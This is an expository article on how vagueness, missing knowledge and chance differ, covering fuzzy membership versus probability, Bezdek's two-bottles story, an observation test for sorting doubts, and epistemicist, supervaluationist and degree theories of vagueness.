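# Telling vagueness, epistemic uncertainty and randomness apart

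## What vagueness, missing knowledge and chance are

Vagueness, missing knowledge and chance are different reasons why a person may be unable to say whether a statement is true. Vagueness is a feature of words and is studied mostly in the philosophy of language, while statisticians routinely deal with missing knowledge and chance. The question "Will it rain heavily here tomorrow?" can involve all three.

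"Heavily" has no sharp boundary. Drizzle is not heavy rain and a cloudburst is, but competent English speakers would hesitate over some steady showers in between, even if they had measured the rainfall. The forecaster also lacks data, because weather stations are far apart, few of them are at sea, and an approaching band of cloud may have passed between them undetected. The weather may also be partly random, meaning that even the exact state of the air tonight would not determine whether tomorrow is wet or dry. Whether the atmosphere is like that is a question for physics, and forecasters don't need to answer it to do their job.

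With more weather stations, the forecaster would know more about the clouds, but "heavily" would be just as vague. The weather service could make the word precise by setting a threshold for "heavy" in millimetres per hour, but this would not add to what the forecaster knows about the clouds. Neither step would reduce the randomness in the process itself, where the most anyone can do is learn the probability of each outcome.

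Everyday English does not clearly separate vagueness, missing knowledge and chance. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a "vague feeling that it will rain", which is a weak expectation and need not involve a word with unclear boundaries.

### Vague words and borderline cases

A vague predicate is a word such as "tall" or "bald" that has borderline cases and no evident sharp cutoff. A borderline case is a thing to which the word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, even for someone who knows all its measurements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a man 1.8 metres in height. Neither measuring him further nor thinking more about the word settles whether he is tall. Naming a comparison group changes which cases are borderline but does not eliminate them, since "tall for an eighteenth-century French man" has borderline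 cases too. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts "Mary has many siblings" with "Mary has 11 siblings", which a count can settle even when it leaves the vaguer claim in doubt.

The condition about measurements matters because many cases are doubtful only until someone applies the right test. A mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese can divide his weight in kilograms by the square of his height in metres, and if she is still unsure, she can check a weight-for-height chart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the boy a relative borderline case if some method could settle the question, and an absolute one if no possible method could. Relative cases are really cases of missing knowledge. For example, murder inquiries used to stall when the suspect had an identical twin, until detectives learned that identical twins have different fingerprints. The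 detectives had lacked a way to tell the twins apart, but the meaning of "murderer" was clear. Vagueness in the strict sense concerns absolute cases, and the range of these cases has no clear boundary either. Twilight, for instance, is the borderline region between day and night, and nobody can name the minute it begins.

The best-known trouble that vague words cause is the sorites paradox, from the Greek *soros*, "heap". Historians usually credit it to Eubulides, a philosopher of the fourth century BC. It takes three lines:

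- A million grains of wheat make a heap.
- If some number of grains makes a heap, then one grain fewer still makes a heap.
- Therefore a single grain makes a heap.

The argument works for any word whose cases can be lined up in small steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) illustrates this for "tall" with a series of heights that starts with one clearly tall and ends with one clearly not tall, each barely below the one before. The middle premise is appealing because a vague word that applies to one of two neighbouring cases seems to apply to the other, a feature philosophers call tolerance.

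The logician George Boolos observed that such a premise has ludicrous consequences even on its own. Here, the premise that a heap is still a heap after losing one grain implies that if a million grains make a heap, so does one. That is a reason to deny the premise, but in classical logic denying it implies that some exact number of grains makes a heap and one grain fewer does not. Theories of vagueness differ largely over whether to accept this cutoff.

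Some philosophers define a vague word as one that generates the sorites paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this is probably a mistake. If someone finds an error in the paradox's argument, the argument may stop seeming paradoxical, but "heap" will be just as vague. It is safer to define a vague word as one that has borderline cases.

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce gave the classic account of vagueness in a 1902 entry for the *Dictionary of Philosophy and Psychology*. He wrote that a proposition is vague when there are possible states of things for which it is "intrinsically uncertain" whether the speaker, had he thought of them, would have taken the proposition to exclude or allow them. He added that this uncertainty arises "because the speaker's habits of language were indeterminate", not because the interpreter lacks knowledge. According to *Vagueness*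 (Black, 1937), Peirce went on to say that the speaker might count the doubtful states as excluded one day and as admitted another, and that his habit remained unsettled precisely because the question had seldom or never come up.

On this account, someone who says "it rained heavily" has often described cloudbursts and drizzle but has rarely had to decide whether a shower in between counts as heavy rain. For a shower in between, even knowing the path of every drop would not help a listener tell whether the remark was true. Peirce's word "uncertain" can mislead, because here it does not mean that anyone lacks a fact. Philosophers who think that vague words have hidden sharp boundaries would disagree, because on their view people don't know where those boundaries lie.

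Vagueness also differs from ambiguity and generality. An ambiguous word has several separate meanings. "Bank", for example, can mean the side of a river or a financial institution, and the speaker can remove the doubt by saying which one they meant. A general term covers many different things, but its boundary can still be sharp. "Over 18" covers both a nineteen-year-old student and a ninety-year-old pensioner, and a birth certificate is enough to tell whether it applies to any given person.

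The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats the vagueness of words as a form of ambiguity in which the rival meanings, such as "taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm", are close together. An example of Black's counts against this view. If we replace "the hall was half full" with a statement that the ratio of people to seats was exactly one half, a single extra person makes the new statement false but not the old one. The speaker never meant the exact ratio, so choosing it does more than select one of the sentence's existing meanings.

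### Missing knowledge, chance and credence

Epistemic uncertainty means not knowing which of several possibilities is true, for lack of information. Smets (1999), in *Theories of Uncertainty*, describes it as a set of possible worlds, exactly one of which is actual, and a person whose data are too poor to identify that one. The uncertainty is therefore a property of the person. It differs from a lack of detail, which Smets calls imprecision. "John has at least two children, and I am sure of it" is imprecise and certain, whereas "John has three children, but I am not sure" is precise and uncertain. People can often be more certain of a claim if they make it less detailed. For example, a forecaster who will not commit to heavy rain may be quite sure of some rain.

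Chance is the probability that a process gives to an outcome, whatever anyone believes. Statisticians also call it aleatory probability, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* calls it physical probability. Smets reports the view that chance is a property of the set-up that generates the event, so a loaded die is biased even if everyone who handles it thinks it is fair. Bruno de Finetti disagreed, and held that all probabilities are degrees of belief.

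A credence is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual way to measure it is through betting. Suppose a ticket pays one dollar if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise. A person's credence in rain is the price, in dollars, at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket, so a price of 70 cents means a credence of 0.7. Betting also gives people a reason to make their credences follow the rules of probability, because someone whose prices break those rules is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses them money whatever happens.

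Credence and chance can differ. If a bent coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads and a person has no idea which way it is bent, a credence of 0.5 in heads is sensible, even though the chance is still 0.7. If the person then learns the chance, and learns nothing else that bears on the toss, the credence should move to 0.7. The philosopher David Lewis made this rule precise in 1980 and named it the Principal Principle. The rule would be trivial if credence and chance were the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Chance versus Randomness* describes it as the most prominent constraint on chance.

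"Randomness" most usefully means that a chance process produces the outcomes, but many writers use the word to mean that a sequence lacks a pattern. The two often occur together, but either can occur without the other. If you throw a pair of dice many times and write 1 for every double six and 0 for every other result, chance produces each entry, but almost all of them are 0s and so are easy to predict. The digits of π show no evident pattern, but a fixed rule produces all of them.

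### Two scales that run from 0 to 1

Probability has exact rules, which the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov set out in 1933. In the simple form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives, there are three:

- No probability is negative: P(A) ≥ 0.
- The whole range of possible outcomes, Ω, has probability 1: P(Ω) = 1.
- If A and B cannot both happen, their probabilities add: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

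With a fair die, each face has probability 1/6, so the probability of a one or a two is 1/3. The rules also imply that P(not A) = 1 − P(A), because A and not-A exclude each other and together cover every possibility. The rules don't determine what P measures. They can apply both to a person's credences and to a die's chances, which is one reason people so easily confuse the two.

Lotfi Zadeh, an electrical engineer at Berkeley, introduced a different scale from 0 to 1. *Fuzzy Sets* (Zadeh, 1965) starts from classes that lack precise criteria of membership, such as "the class of tall men" and the class of numbers much greater than 1. An ordinary set either contains a thing or does not. A fuzzy set assigns each thing a membership degree, a number from 0 to 1 for how far the thing belongs. The rule that assigns the degrees is the membership function. If it uses only the values 0 and 1, the fuzzy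 set is an ordinary set.

For "tall", one might let the degree be 0 up to 1.70 metres and 1 from 1.90 metres upwards, with a straight line between:

tall(h) = (h − 1.70) / 0.20, for heights h from 1.70 to 1.90 metres.

A man of 1.75 metres is then tall to degree 0.25, and a man of 1.80 metres to degree 0.5. The end points and the straight line are arbitrary, but any such function for "tall" must never give a taller man a lower degree than a shorter one, as Dubois, Esteva and colleagues explain in *An information-based discussion of borderline cases in categorization*. Zadeh called a function of this kind precise but subjective.

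Zadeh also stated that degrees of membership are not probabilities. He granted that a membership function resembles a probability function, but wrote that "the notion of a fuzzy set is completely nonstatistical in nature". The imprecision he had in mind came from the lack of sharp criteria for belonging to a class, not from random variables. His own figures support this. For "much greater than 1", he gave the number 100 a degree of 0.95 and the number 500 a degree of 1. These could not be the probabilities that some unknown number is 100 or is 500, since the two exclude each other and the sum is 1.95. They are possible as membership degrees because one number's membership in the class does not limit the other's.

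A man who is known to be 1.80 metres tall belongs to the set of tall men to degree 0.5. This is a different sort of number from the 0.5 probability that a fair coin lands heads, because the man's height is not in doubt. Smets describes a membership degree as how strongly a well-known world belongs to an ill-defined set.

### How writers group the three

Smets comes close to dividing the subject into vagueness, missing knowledge and chance, but he groups the items under two headings, imprecision and uncertainty. Imprecision, which he regards as a property of the data, includes vagueness and fuzziness. Uncertainty includes chance, its objective form, and belief, its subjective form. This arrangement is slightly awkward because he also calls uncertainty a property of the person, yet a loaded die is biased whether or not anyone is there.

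Dubois and colleagues start from borderline cases and find six kinds of situation that produce them. In one, the property is gradual, such as "tall". In others, the property has a sharp boundary, but the observer does not know where it is or lacks some of the relevant facts about the objects. Their "vagueness in a broad sense" therefore includes much missing knowledge, including cases that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy would class as merely relative borderline cases. They also note that Zadeh used the term more narrowly in 1978, calling a statement vague only if it contains fuzzy words and is too unspecific for its purpose.

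Another scheme treats randomness as a kind of uncertainty and contrasts both with vagueness. Pan and Xu (2017), in *Redefinition of the concept of fuzzy set based on vague partition*, defend it by arguing that better knowledge or equipment will often remove uncertainty but has no bearing on vagueness. This is a good reason to separate vagueness from missing knowledge, but a weaker reason to group chance with missing knowledge, since no instrument would let an observer know the outcome of a truly chancy process in advance. Pan and Xu also describe randomness as the absence of an intelligible pattern in a sequence. Randomness in that sense need not involve uncertainty, because someone reading a printed page of patternless digits can see what every digit is. Their scheme works better if randomness means production by chance. Before dice land, more than one result is possible and nobody knows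 which will occur, which is enough to meet the definition of uncertainty they borrow from the writer Douglas Hubbard.

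## Ask what doubt would remain after the outcome is observed

Pan and Xu borrow their definition of uncertainty from Hubbard's *How to Measure Anything*, a book for managers that reached its second edition in 2010. Hubbard defines uncertainty as the lack of complete certainty, "that is, the existence of more than ...", and adds that the true outcome, state, result or value "is not known". He defines the measurement of uncertainty as "a set of probabilities assigned to a set of possibilities". His example is a 60% chance that a market will more than double in five years, a 30% chance that it will grow more slowly and a 10% chance that it will shrink. Other wordings are also attributed to him, such as "a state of having limited knowledge" in the New World Encyclopedia.

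A borderline case can leave people in doubt without meeting the 2010 definition, and the observation test uses this to recognise vagueness. In this test, we ask whether any doubt would remain after someone had seen the outcome and taken every relevant measurement. Only doubt that came from a vague word would remain, because the observations would settle any doubt that came from missing knowledge or chance.

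### What Hubbard's definition requires

"More than one possibility" means that, as far as the person knows, things could be at least two ways. A stranger behind a wall has only one height, but 1.75 metres and 1.85 metres are both possibilities for someone who cannot see over it. "Not known" adds that one of the possibilities is true and the person cannot tell which. Two people can therefore differ in their uncertainty about the same thing. For example, a car dealer knows the price of a car, but a customer does not until they see the price tag.

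The magazine Analytics (2014) describes the position behind a later edition of the book as generally Bayesian, which means a probability measures what an observer knows. Hubbard's method fits this description. He trains experts until they are right about 90% of the time when they say they are 90% certain, then asks them for ranges. Security experts at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, were 90% certain that the department would suffer two to four agency-wide virus attacks a year.

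To measure uncertainty in Hubbard's way, a forecaster must also be able to list the possibilities and tell them apart. In the market example, the possibilities exclude one another and cover every outcome except a market that stays exactly the same size. Five years later, anyone with the sales figures can say which one came true. If the forecaster had instead written that the market would "do well", "do fairly well" or "do badly", the percentages could still add up to 100, but people looking at the same sales figures might disagree about which forecast had come true.

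A case can be borderline even when only one state of the world is possible. If a nurse has just measured a man at 1.80 metres, everyone in the room knows his height, but they may still hesitate to call him tall. "He is tall" and "he is not tall" describe the same man at the same height, so they are not two different ways he could be, and choosing between them would tell nobody anything new about his body.

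### Tomorrow's tyres and today's cars

The Czech logician Vilém Novák similarly separates uncertainty from vagueness in *Fuzzy vs. Probabilistic Techniques in Time Series Analysis* (2018), treating them as two sides of something wider that he calls indeterminacy. An earlier paper from the University of Ostrava, *Indeterminacy, linguistic semantics and fuzzy logic*, makes the same distinction and pairs uncertainty with probability theory and vagueness with fuzzy logic.

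Novák illustrates uncertainty with a tyre company. The company knows it made, say, 300 tyres today. It may expect to make 350 tomorrow but cannot be sure, because something may go wrong on the production line. Once the company has counted tomorrow's tyres, the uncertainty is gone.

Novák's example of vagueness is a person who has $50,000 to cover all their expenses and is looking at three cars. For this person, the $20,000 car is not expensive, the $48,000 car is, and the $35,000 car is neither really expensive nor especially cheap. All three cars exist and their prices are known, so the buyer has no result to wait for. The difficulty is deciding which cars count as expensive. He observes that anyone can point to an expensive car but nobody can point to all of them.

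He describes this as a contrast between potential and actual things. Tomorrow's tyres are potential because many different totals are possible and only one will occur. The cars are actual because they are all there at once, and the buyer is only trying to sort them. Novák adds that probability theory has to treat potential outcomes as if they were actual. Only one face of a die can come up on a throw, but the mathematician lists the numbers from 1 to 6 as a complete set before giving each a probability.

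Pan and Xu make almost the same argument. They say that uncertainty ends once an experiment is over and its result is known, whereas vagueness depends on the object and on how people describe it, and does not go away with time. They compare this difference to the one between "potentiality and factuality".

The appeal to time is the weakest part of this argument. Uncertainty ends when someone learns the result, so an outcome that has occurred but nobody has seen is still uncertain. Novák allows for this when he says that a lack of knowledge can also concern the past. Vagueness can affect potential things as well as actual ones. "The factory will make a lot of tyres tomorrow" is about a potential batch, and if the total turns out to be 320, people may still hesitate over whether that is "a lot".

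Time can also change which cases are borderline. Pan and Xu say that "tall" should have very different membership functions for Japanese men in 1900 and in 2016, and they hold time and place fixed for the rest of their paper. A narrower version of their argument is sound. Learning a result removes the uncertainty about that result but does not make anyone's words more precise.

### How to apply the test

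The observation test has four steps.

1. Write down the claim and list the measurements that bear on it. If the claim is about an event, include the outcome. If it contains a word such as "tall" or "expensive", include the comparison group. If a word has several separate meanings, choose one.
2. Suppose that you know everything on the list exactly.
3. Ask whether competent speakers who knew the same things could still hesitate over the claim, or disagree about it without either of them having made a mistake.
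4. Name what is left. If nobody would hesitate, the doubt came from missing knowledge, chance or both. If people would still hesitate, the claim is vague in this case, and any doubt that the measurements removed came from missing knowledge or chance.

Before a die is rolled, we don't know whether the claim "The next roll of this die will be a six" is true. If it lands on four, nobody who sees it will doubt that the claim was false, so the earlier doubt did not come from vagueness. The test does not show whether that doubt came from chance or from ignorance of exactly how the thrower's hand would move.

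The list of facts has to include the outcome. If it contained only facts available before the throw, and the die were truly chancy, the doubt would remain after every measurement and look like vagueness. Even "landing on a six" has an occasional borderline case, when the die comes to rest tilted against the edge of the board and players usually roll again.

In *Fuzzy Logic with Engineering Applications*, Ross (2010) contrasts asking whether a stranger is over six feet tall with asking whether the stranger is nearly six feet tall. An accurate measurement settles whether the stranger is over six feet. Before anyone takes it, height data from many people can supply a probability. The measurement may not settle whether the stranger is nearly six feet tall, because "nearly" has no sharp boundary.

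Whether any doubt remains depends on the stranger's measured height. Nobody would say that someone five feet tall is nearly six feet tall, but people might hesitate over someone who is five feet nine. So before measuring the stranger, you can know that "nearly six feet tall" is vague without knowing whether the stranger is a borderline case. It helps to go through steps 2 and 3 for several plausible heights.

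"This car is expensive" often involves both kinds of doubt at first. Someone who sees the car may not know its price, or whether the speaker means expensive for a student or expensive for a sports car. Both unknowns belong on the list. In Novák's example, the price is $35,000 and the buyer's budget is $50,000. A competent speaker who knows both figures could still hesitate to call the car expensive, and the remaining doubt is about the word "expensive". If the price had turned out to be $48,000, the same claim would have left no doubt.

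For some words, the list has no clear end. Pan and Xu give the example of a "good" student, where people disagree even about which qualities count. In such cases, we can suppose that the speakers know every fact about the student, without having to list which facts matter. If they still disagree, more information about the student will not help. Asking what they want the word for may help, since a tutor choosing a research assistant may care about different qualities than one choosing a team captain.

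### Bezdek's two bottles

The best-known story about the difference between membership and probability comes from *Fuzzy Models* (Bezdek, 1993), the editorial that opened the first issue of *IEEE Transactions on Fuzzy Systems*. A traveller who has spent a week in the desert without a drink finds two bottles and must choose one to drink from. The label on bottle A gives the liquid a membership degree of 0.91 in the fuzzy set of drinkable liquids. The label on bottle B gives a probability of 0.91 that the liquid is drinkable.

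Bezdek expects most people to choose A. A's membership degree of 0.91 means the liquid is fairly similar to a perfectly drinkable one, such as pure water. It might be swamp water, but it would not be hydrochloric acid. A probability of 0.91 means the liquid would be drinkable in about 91% of many such trials, and in the rest it might be deadly.

Then the traveller examines the bottles and finds beer in A and hydrochloric acid in B. The probability that B is drinkable drops from 0.91 to 0, but A's membership degree stays at 0.91 because it was a description of the liquid all along.

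Retellings often round both figures to 0.9 and say that bottle A contains swamp water, but in the editorial swamp water is only a guess about A's contents before anyone has looked. Ross uses two glasses and a figure of 0.95. He also covers the case where the liquid turns out to be harmless, so the probability rises to 1.

The traveller should not always prefer the membership label. If both figures were 0.5, Bezdek expects many people to switch to B, because an even chance of a good drink would be better than a liquid that is presumably unfit to drink. He also says that this depends entirely on the membership function, which the modeller has to choose. The story relies on the modeller having chosen sensibly and not given acid a high degree.

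The two labels also reflect different amounts of knowledge, which complicates the comparison. Whoever graded bottle A must have known roughly what was in it, while whoever labelled B did not, so some of A's appeal is that someone has already checked it. The traveller is still uncertain about what A contains, since beer and swamp water might both have a degree of 0.91. A's figure is sure to stay the same after the bottle is opened only if the grader knew the liquid. If the grader had guessed from the shape of the bottle, opening it could change A's figure too.

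Woodall and Davis (1994), in *Comments on "Editorial"*, objected that probability can be used in a way much closer to Bezdek's use of membership, and that this weakens the argument for membership. In a mailing-list message, Grosof (2000) suggested one way to do this, by reading a membership degree as the probability that a person would say the thing belongs to the class. The 0.91 could then be the probability that a randomly chosen person, shown the liquid in bottle A, would call it drinkable. Finding out that the liquid is beer would not change this probability.

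Bezdek (1994) replied with two more illustrations in *The thirsty traveler visits Gamont*. He said he did not have a poor opinion of probability but believed fuzzy membership was more useful in some cases. He had similarly written in the editorial that the only criterion for judging a model is how well it works.

Woodall and Davis have a good point if the story is meant to prove that people need fuzzy sets. A number that stays the same when someone opens the bottle need not be a membership degree. But their objection does not undermine the observation test. Even someone who uses only probabilities needs one number for the chance that the bottle holds a given liquid and another for how people apply the word "drinkable" to that liquid. Opening the bottle shows which liquid it holds, but people may still disagree about whether to call it drinkable.

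### When nobody can make the observation

People apply this test by supposing that they know the facts, even if they could never find them out. For example, nobody recorded whether rain fell on a certain field on a certain day three thousand years ago, and probably nobody will ever know. But a person standing in the field that day with a rain gauge could easily have found out, so the doubt comes from missing knowledge, even if nobody can ever recover it.

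This test is harder to apply to options that nobody took. Suppose a woman puts a coin back in her pocket without tossing it, then wonders whether it would have landed heads. If coin tosses are truly chancy, there may be no fact about how that toss would have gone, so it is unclear what she should suppose in step 2. She can still describe each possible result in full and ask whether anyone would hesitate over the word "heads" in any of them. Nobody would if the coin is lying flat. The question about the untossed coin may have no answer, but not because the word "heads" is vague.

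A woman might wonder whether she would have been happy if she had taken a job in another city. She can imagine one version of that life in complete detail, including her work, her friends and her daily moods, and still hesitate to call it happy. Her question is vague as well as being about something that never happened.

Measurements also leave some error, which is easy to mistake for vagueness. *Uncertainty*, from the German Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR), describes uncertainty as a lack of knowledge about a variable that is "defined in principle", which a more precise measurement method or a refined model can reduce. Suppose a tape measure accurate to within a centimetre shows a man's height as 1.80 metres. A better instrument might settle whether he is slightly over or slightly under 1.80 metres, but no instrument would settle whether he is tall. One way to tell the two kinds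 of doubt apart is to ask whether a tape ten times as accurate would reduce the doubt.

This check stops working at very fine scales, because the quantity may not have a sharp definition. People are slightly taller in the morning than in the evening, and hair and posture make a difference too. Someone who wanted a man's height to a tenth of a millimetre would first have to say when and how he should stand. Black made a similar point about geometry in a passage that Ross quotes, remarking that a drawn line looks like "a kind of corrugated trench" under a microscope. For most purposes this does not matter, but it means that a quantity "defined in principle" may be defined only to a certain precision, so even a numerical claim can be slightly vague.

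### Choosing a cutoff is a decision

People can also end a doubt by agreeing on a cutoff, which philosophers call stipulation. A weather service does this when it sets a threshold for "heavy" rain without having found out where "heavy" really begins.

Hubbard describes a larger case from his consulting work. The Department of Veterans Affairs was considering seven computer security projects that would cost about $130 million over five years. He asked the staff what they meant by "IT security". They agreed that it could be better, but found they did not know exactly what the term covered. A hacker getting into a system was clearly a breach, but they were less sure about the theft of a laptop or a fire at a data centre.

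According to Hubbard, none of the staff had thought about these details before, and they did not have rival definitions in mind. This fits Peirce's account of vagueness as unsettled habits of language. After discussing concrete examples, the staff agreed that better security would mean fewer and less severe events from a specific list that included virus attacks, unauthorised access and certain disasters.

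The staff put fire on the list. Hubbard concedes that someone could justifiably say a fire is not, strictly speaking, an IT security risk, but the staff decided that within their organisation they did mean to include it. No inspection of the data centre could have shown whether they were right. They also estimated that they should expect two to four virus attacks a year, and the following years could prove that estimate wrong.

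One way to tell a decision from a discovery is to ask what would count as a mistake. A measurement is mistaken if it does not match the thing measured. A cutoff may be unfair, inconvenient or far from ordinary usage, but it can be mistaken in that sense only if words already have hidden boundaries.

Discoveries can still be good reasons for choosing one cutoff over another. In an exercise in Ross, students suppose that waste in a river does no harm to the ecosystem up to 250 milligrams per litre, on a standard measure of pollution, and significant harm above that level. Finding that level would be a discovery. An authority could then sensibly define "polluted" as "above 250 milligrams per litre", but adopting that definition would still be a decision.

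A probability for a vague claim often depends on a decision of this kind. Ross imagines a bag full of ellipses and asks for the probability of drawing an "approximate circle". He gives each shape a membership degree according to *r*, its width divided by its height:

degree = exp(−3(*r* − 1)²)

A perfect circle has *r* = 1, so its degree is 1. Ross says that nobody can work out the probability without first choosing the degree above which a shape counts as an approximate circle. With a cutoff of 0.9, shapes with *r* between about 0.81 and 1.19 count. Lowering the cutoff to 0.8 widens the range to between about 0.73 and 1.27. If 20 of the 100 shapes in the bag fall in the narrower range and 30 in the wider one, the probability is 0.2 with the first cutoff and 0.3 with the second. The shapes are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of cutoff.

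People often settle a borderline case by acting, without laying down a rule. Bezdek gives the example of a driving instructor who tells a learner approaching a red light to "apply the brakes pretty soon", because an instruction to start braking 74 feet from the crosswalk would be too precise to follow. The learner still has to press the pedal at some exact point. If that point happens to be 74 feet from the crosswalk, nobody would conclude that "pretty soon" had meant 74 feet.

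For some words, no one could state a complete cutoff. In a 1981 passage that Ross quotes, the philosopher W. V. Quine imagines taking a table apart one molecule at a time and asks when it stops being a table. He says that no stipulation will help, however arbitrary. Quine argues that if every statement is to be either true or false, we must suppose an exact boundary exists, down to the last molecule, even though we cannot specify it.

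## Decide whether a borderline case has an unknown answer

Suppose people know that a man measures 179 centimetres and still hesitate to call him tall. According to the observation test, their doubt comes from the word "tall", but the test does not settle whether "Is he tall?" has a correct answer that nobody knows. Philosophers who think there is no correct answer disagree about what is true of the man instead. Whether there is an unknown answer affects how doubts are sorted, because if there is one, vagueness is one more kind of missing knowledge.

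### A sharp cutoff that nobody can know

Epistemicism is the view that vague words have sharp boundaries and that vagueness is our ignorance of where those boundaries are. Its main modern defenders are the philosophers Roy Sorensen and Timothy Williamson, and Williamson's 1994 book *Vagueness* contains the best-known version. On this view, some exact height separates the tall men in a comparison group from the rest, and the man of 179 centimetres is on one side of it. Classical logic needs no changes. The sorites paradox fails because one of its steps is false, although nobody can say which.

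Most people find it hard to believe that a borderline case has an unknown answer. In *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, Wright (1995) remarked that the idea would seem hardly better than a superstition if Williamson and Sorensen had not tried to explain how it could be true. But he also pointed out that no one observes that the meaning of "tall" is unsettled, as the rival view claims. We observe people hesitating and disagreeing, and unsettled meaning is a rough theory of why they do.

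Epistemicists have to explain what determines where a vague word's cutoff falls. Williamson says the whole pattern of people's use of the word determines it, in a way too complicated for anyone to work out. If usage favours neither calling a man tall nor calling him not tall, Williamson treats falsehood as the default, so the man would not be tall. But a default may not always be available. Usage might connect the name "Kilimanjaro" equally well to two slightly different masses of rock, neither of which is the default.

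They also have to explain why nobody can find the cutoff. Suppose 100 grains make a heap and 99 do not. Nobody can know that 99 grains make a heap, because it is false. A pile of 100 looks just the same, so nobody can know by looking that it is a heap either, even though it is. This covers people who only look at the pile. Someone who has counted the grains can tell 100 from 99 and still cannot say which is a heap, so Williamson needs a longer argument. It goes roughly like this:

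1. A person who knows something is not right by luck. Her belief would also be true in very similar situations that she cannot tell apart from the real one. This is the margin for error. Someone looking at a crowd of exactly 20,000 may believe that at least 20,000 people are there. She is right, but she would have believed the same about a crowd of 19,999, so she does not know it. She may well know that there are at least 10,000.
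2. The cutoff for "tall" depends on how people use the word. If some of them had used it a little differently, the cutoff would have been a little higher or lower.
3. No speaker could detect such a small change in the cutoff.
4. Suppose the cutoff is in fact 180 centimetres. Someone who says that the man of 179 centimetres is not tall is right. But if usage had put the cutoff at 178.5 centimetres, she would have said the same thing and been wrong.
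5. She was therefore right by luck and did not know that he is not tall. The same applies to any height close enough to the cutoff, and those heights are the borderline cases.

Williamson also has a formal model, which the computer scientist Joseph Halpern applies to heights. In *Intransitivity and Vagueness* (Halpern, 2004), a statement is clearly true in a situation if it is true in every situation within some fixed distance α. If the cutoff is *t*, a man of height *h* is clearly tall when

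*h* ≥ *t* + α.

With a cutoff of 180 centimetres and a margin of 2, men are clearly tall from 182 centimetres upwards and clearly not tall below 178. Applying the rule twice gives *h* ≥ *t* + 2α, so it is clear that a man is clearly tall only if he is at least 184 centimetres. A man of 183 centimetres is clearly tall, but it is not clear that he is. The model therefore allows for borderline cases of "clearly tall", and it fits Williamson's claim that people can know something without knowing that they know it.

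If epistemicists are right, the doubt about the measured man is ignorance that no instrument could remove. Asking more people would not help either, because nobody knows how to calculate the cutoff from their answers.

Halpern doubts the argument's first step even for ordinary measurements. He imagines a robot whose sensor measures sugar in units of ten grains, with a small error. With 16 grains in the cup, the sensor may show 2, but with 15 it can show at most 1. If there are 16 grains and the sensor shows 2, a robot that knows how its sensor works can therefore rule out 15. So it can sometimes distinguish amounts that differ by only one grain. Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, objects that some quantities, such as the number of seats in a stadium, would have been the same in every similar situation. A correct belief about such a number could not easily have been false,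 even if it rested on a rough estimate.

Step 4 has a related difficulty. If "tall", as we actually use it, excludes men of 179 centimetres, then the fact that such a man is not tall could not easily have been otherwise, although the sentence "He is not tall" could easily have meant something different. Williamson therefore has to assume that people know something only if the words they use to express it would also have been true in similar situations where those words meant something slightly different. Magidor and Kearns, in *Epistemicism about vagueness and meta-linguistic safety*, describe cases in which a belief fails this condition and still seems to be knowledge. They add that even if knowledge did require meeting the condition, this would not show that cutoffs are unknowable.

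These objections weaken the explanation of why we are ignorant, but they do not show that there is no cutoff. *Vagueness, Ignorance, and Margins for Error* (Machina and Deutsch, 2002) addresses the view itself, noting that physics includes a kind of inexactness that nobody can remove and that physicists do not usually interpret as ignorance. So the fact that no observation would end a doubt is not enough to show that there is a hidden answer.

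### True on every way of sharpening the word

The philosopher Kit Fine gave a different account in 1975. On his theory, supervaluationism, people's use of "tall" leaves its meaning incomplete. They could complete it in many ways that fit how they already use the word, each with its own exact cutoff. A statement is true if it is true on every such completion of its words' meanings, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither.

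Alxatib and Pelletier (2011), in *The Psychology of Vagueness*, illustrate this with just three cutoffs, at 177, 180 and 182 centimetres. A man of 185 centimetres is tall on all three, so it is true that he is tall. A man of 170 centimetres is tall on none. For the man of 179 centimetres, the results are mixed:

| Statement | Cutoff 177 | Cutoff 180 | Cutoff 182 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He is tall | true | false | false | neither |
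| He is not tall | false | true | true | neither |
| He is tall or not tall | true | true | true | true |
| He is tall and not tall | false | false | false | false |

"He is tall or not tall" stays true because every cutoff puts him on one side or the other, though not always the same side. Similar reasoning applies to the sorites paradox. Every cutoff for "heap" makes some exact number of grains the smallest heap, so "removing one grain never turns a heap into a non-heap" is false on every cutoff. But that number varies with the cutoff, so "this is the smallest number of grains that makes a heap" is not true of any particular number.

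This means that "There is a smallest number of grains that makes a heap" is true, although nobody could give a true example. Epistemicists also accept this sentence, but they think one sharpening is the correct one. Supervaluationists think none of them is, so there is no unknown number to discover.

Supervaluationism keeps every logical truth of classical logic but loses some of its rules, including the rule that "If A, then B" is true whenever the truth of A guarantees the truth of B. If we call a man "definitely tall" when he is tall on every sharpening, then whenever "He is tall" is true, "He is definitely tall" is true as well. But "If he is tall, he is definitely tall" is not true of the man of 179 centimetres, because with the cutoff at 177 he is tall but not definitely tall.

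### Truth in degrees

Degree theorists hold that "He is tall" can be partly true. They can treat degrees of membership as degrees of truth. With the straight-line membership function from earlier, which rises from 0 at 170 centimetres to 1 at 190, "He is tall" is then 0.45 true of the man of 179 centimetres and 0.6 true of a man of 182 centimetres.

This gives an appealing explanation of the sorites paradox. With that function, a one-millimetre drop in a man's height lowers the degree of truth by at most 0.005. Under a common rule for "if", every step of the argument is then at least 0.995 true. People accept each step because they do not notice the difference between true and almost true, but 200 such drops are enough to take the degree of truth from 1 to 0.

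The philosopher Nicholas Smith builds his definition of vagueness on this idea in *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth* (2008). According to Williams's (2011) review of the book, Smith calls a word vague if, whenever two things are very similar in the relevant respects, statements applying the word to them are very similar in truth. A sharp cutoff violates this condition, because a difference of one millimetre would separate a wholly false statement from a wholly true one.

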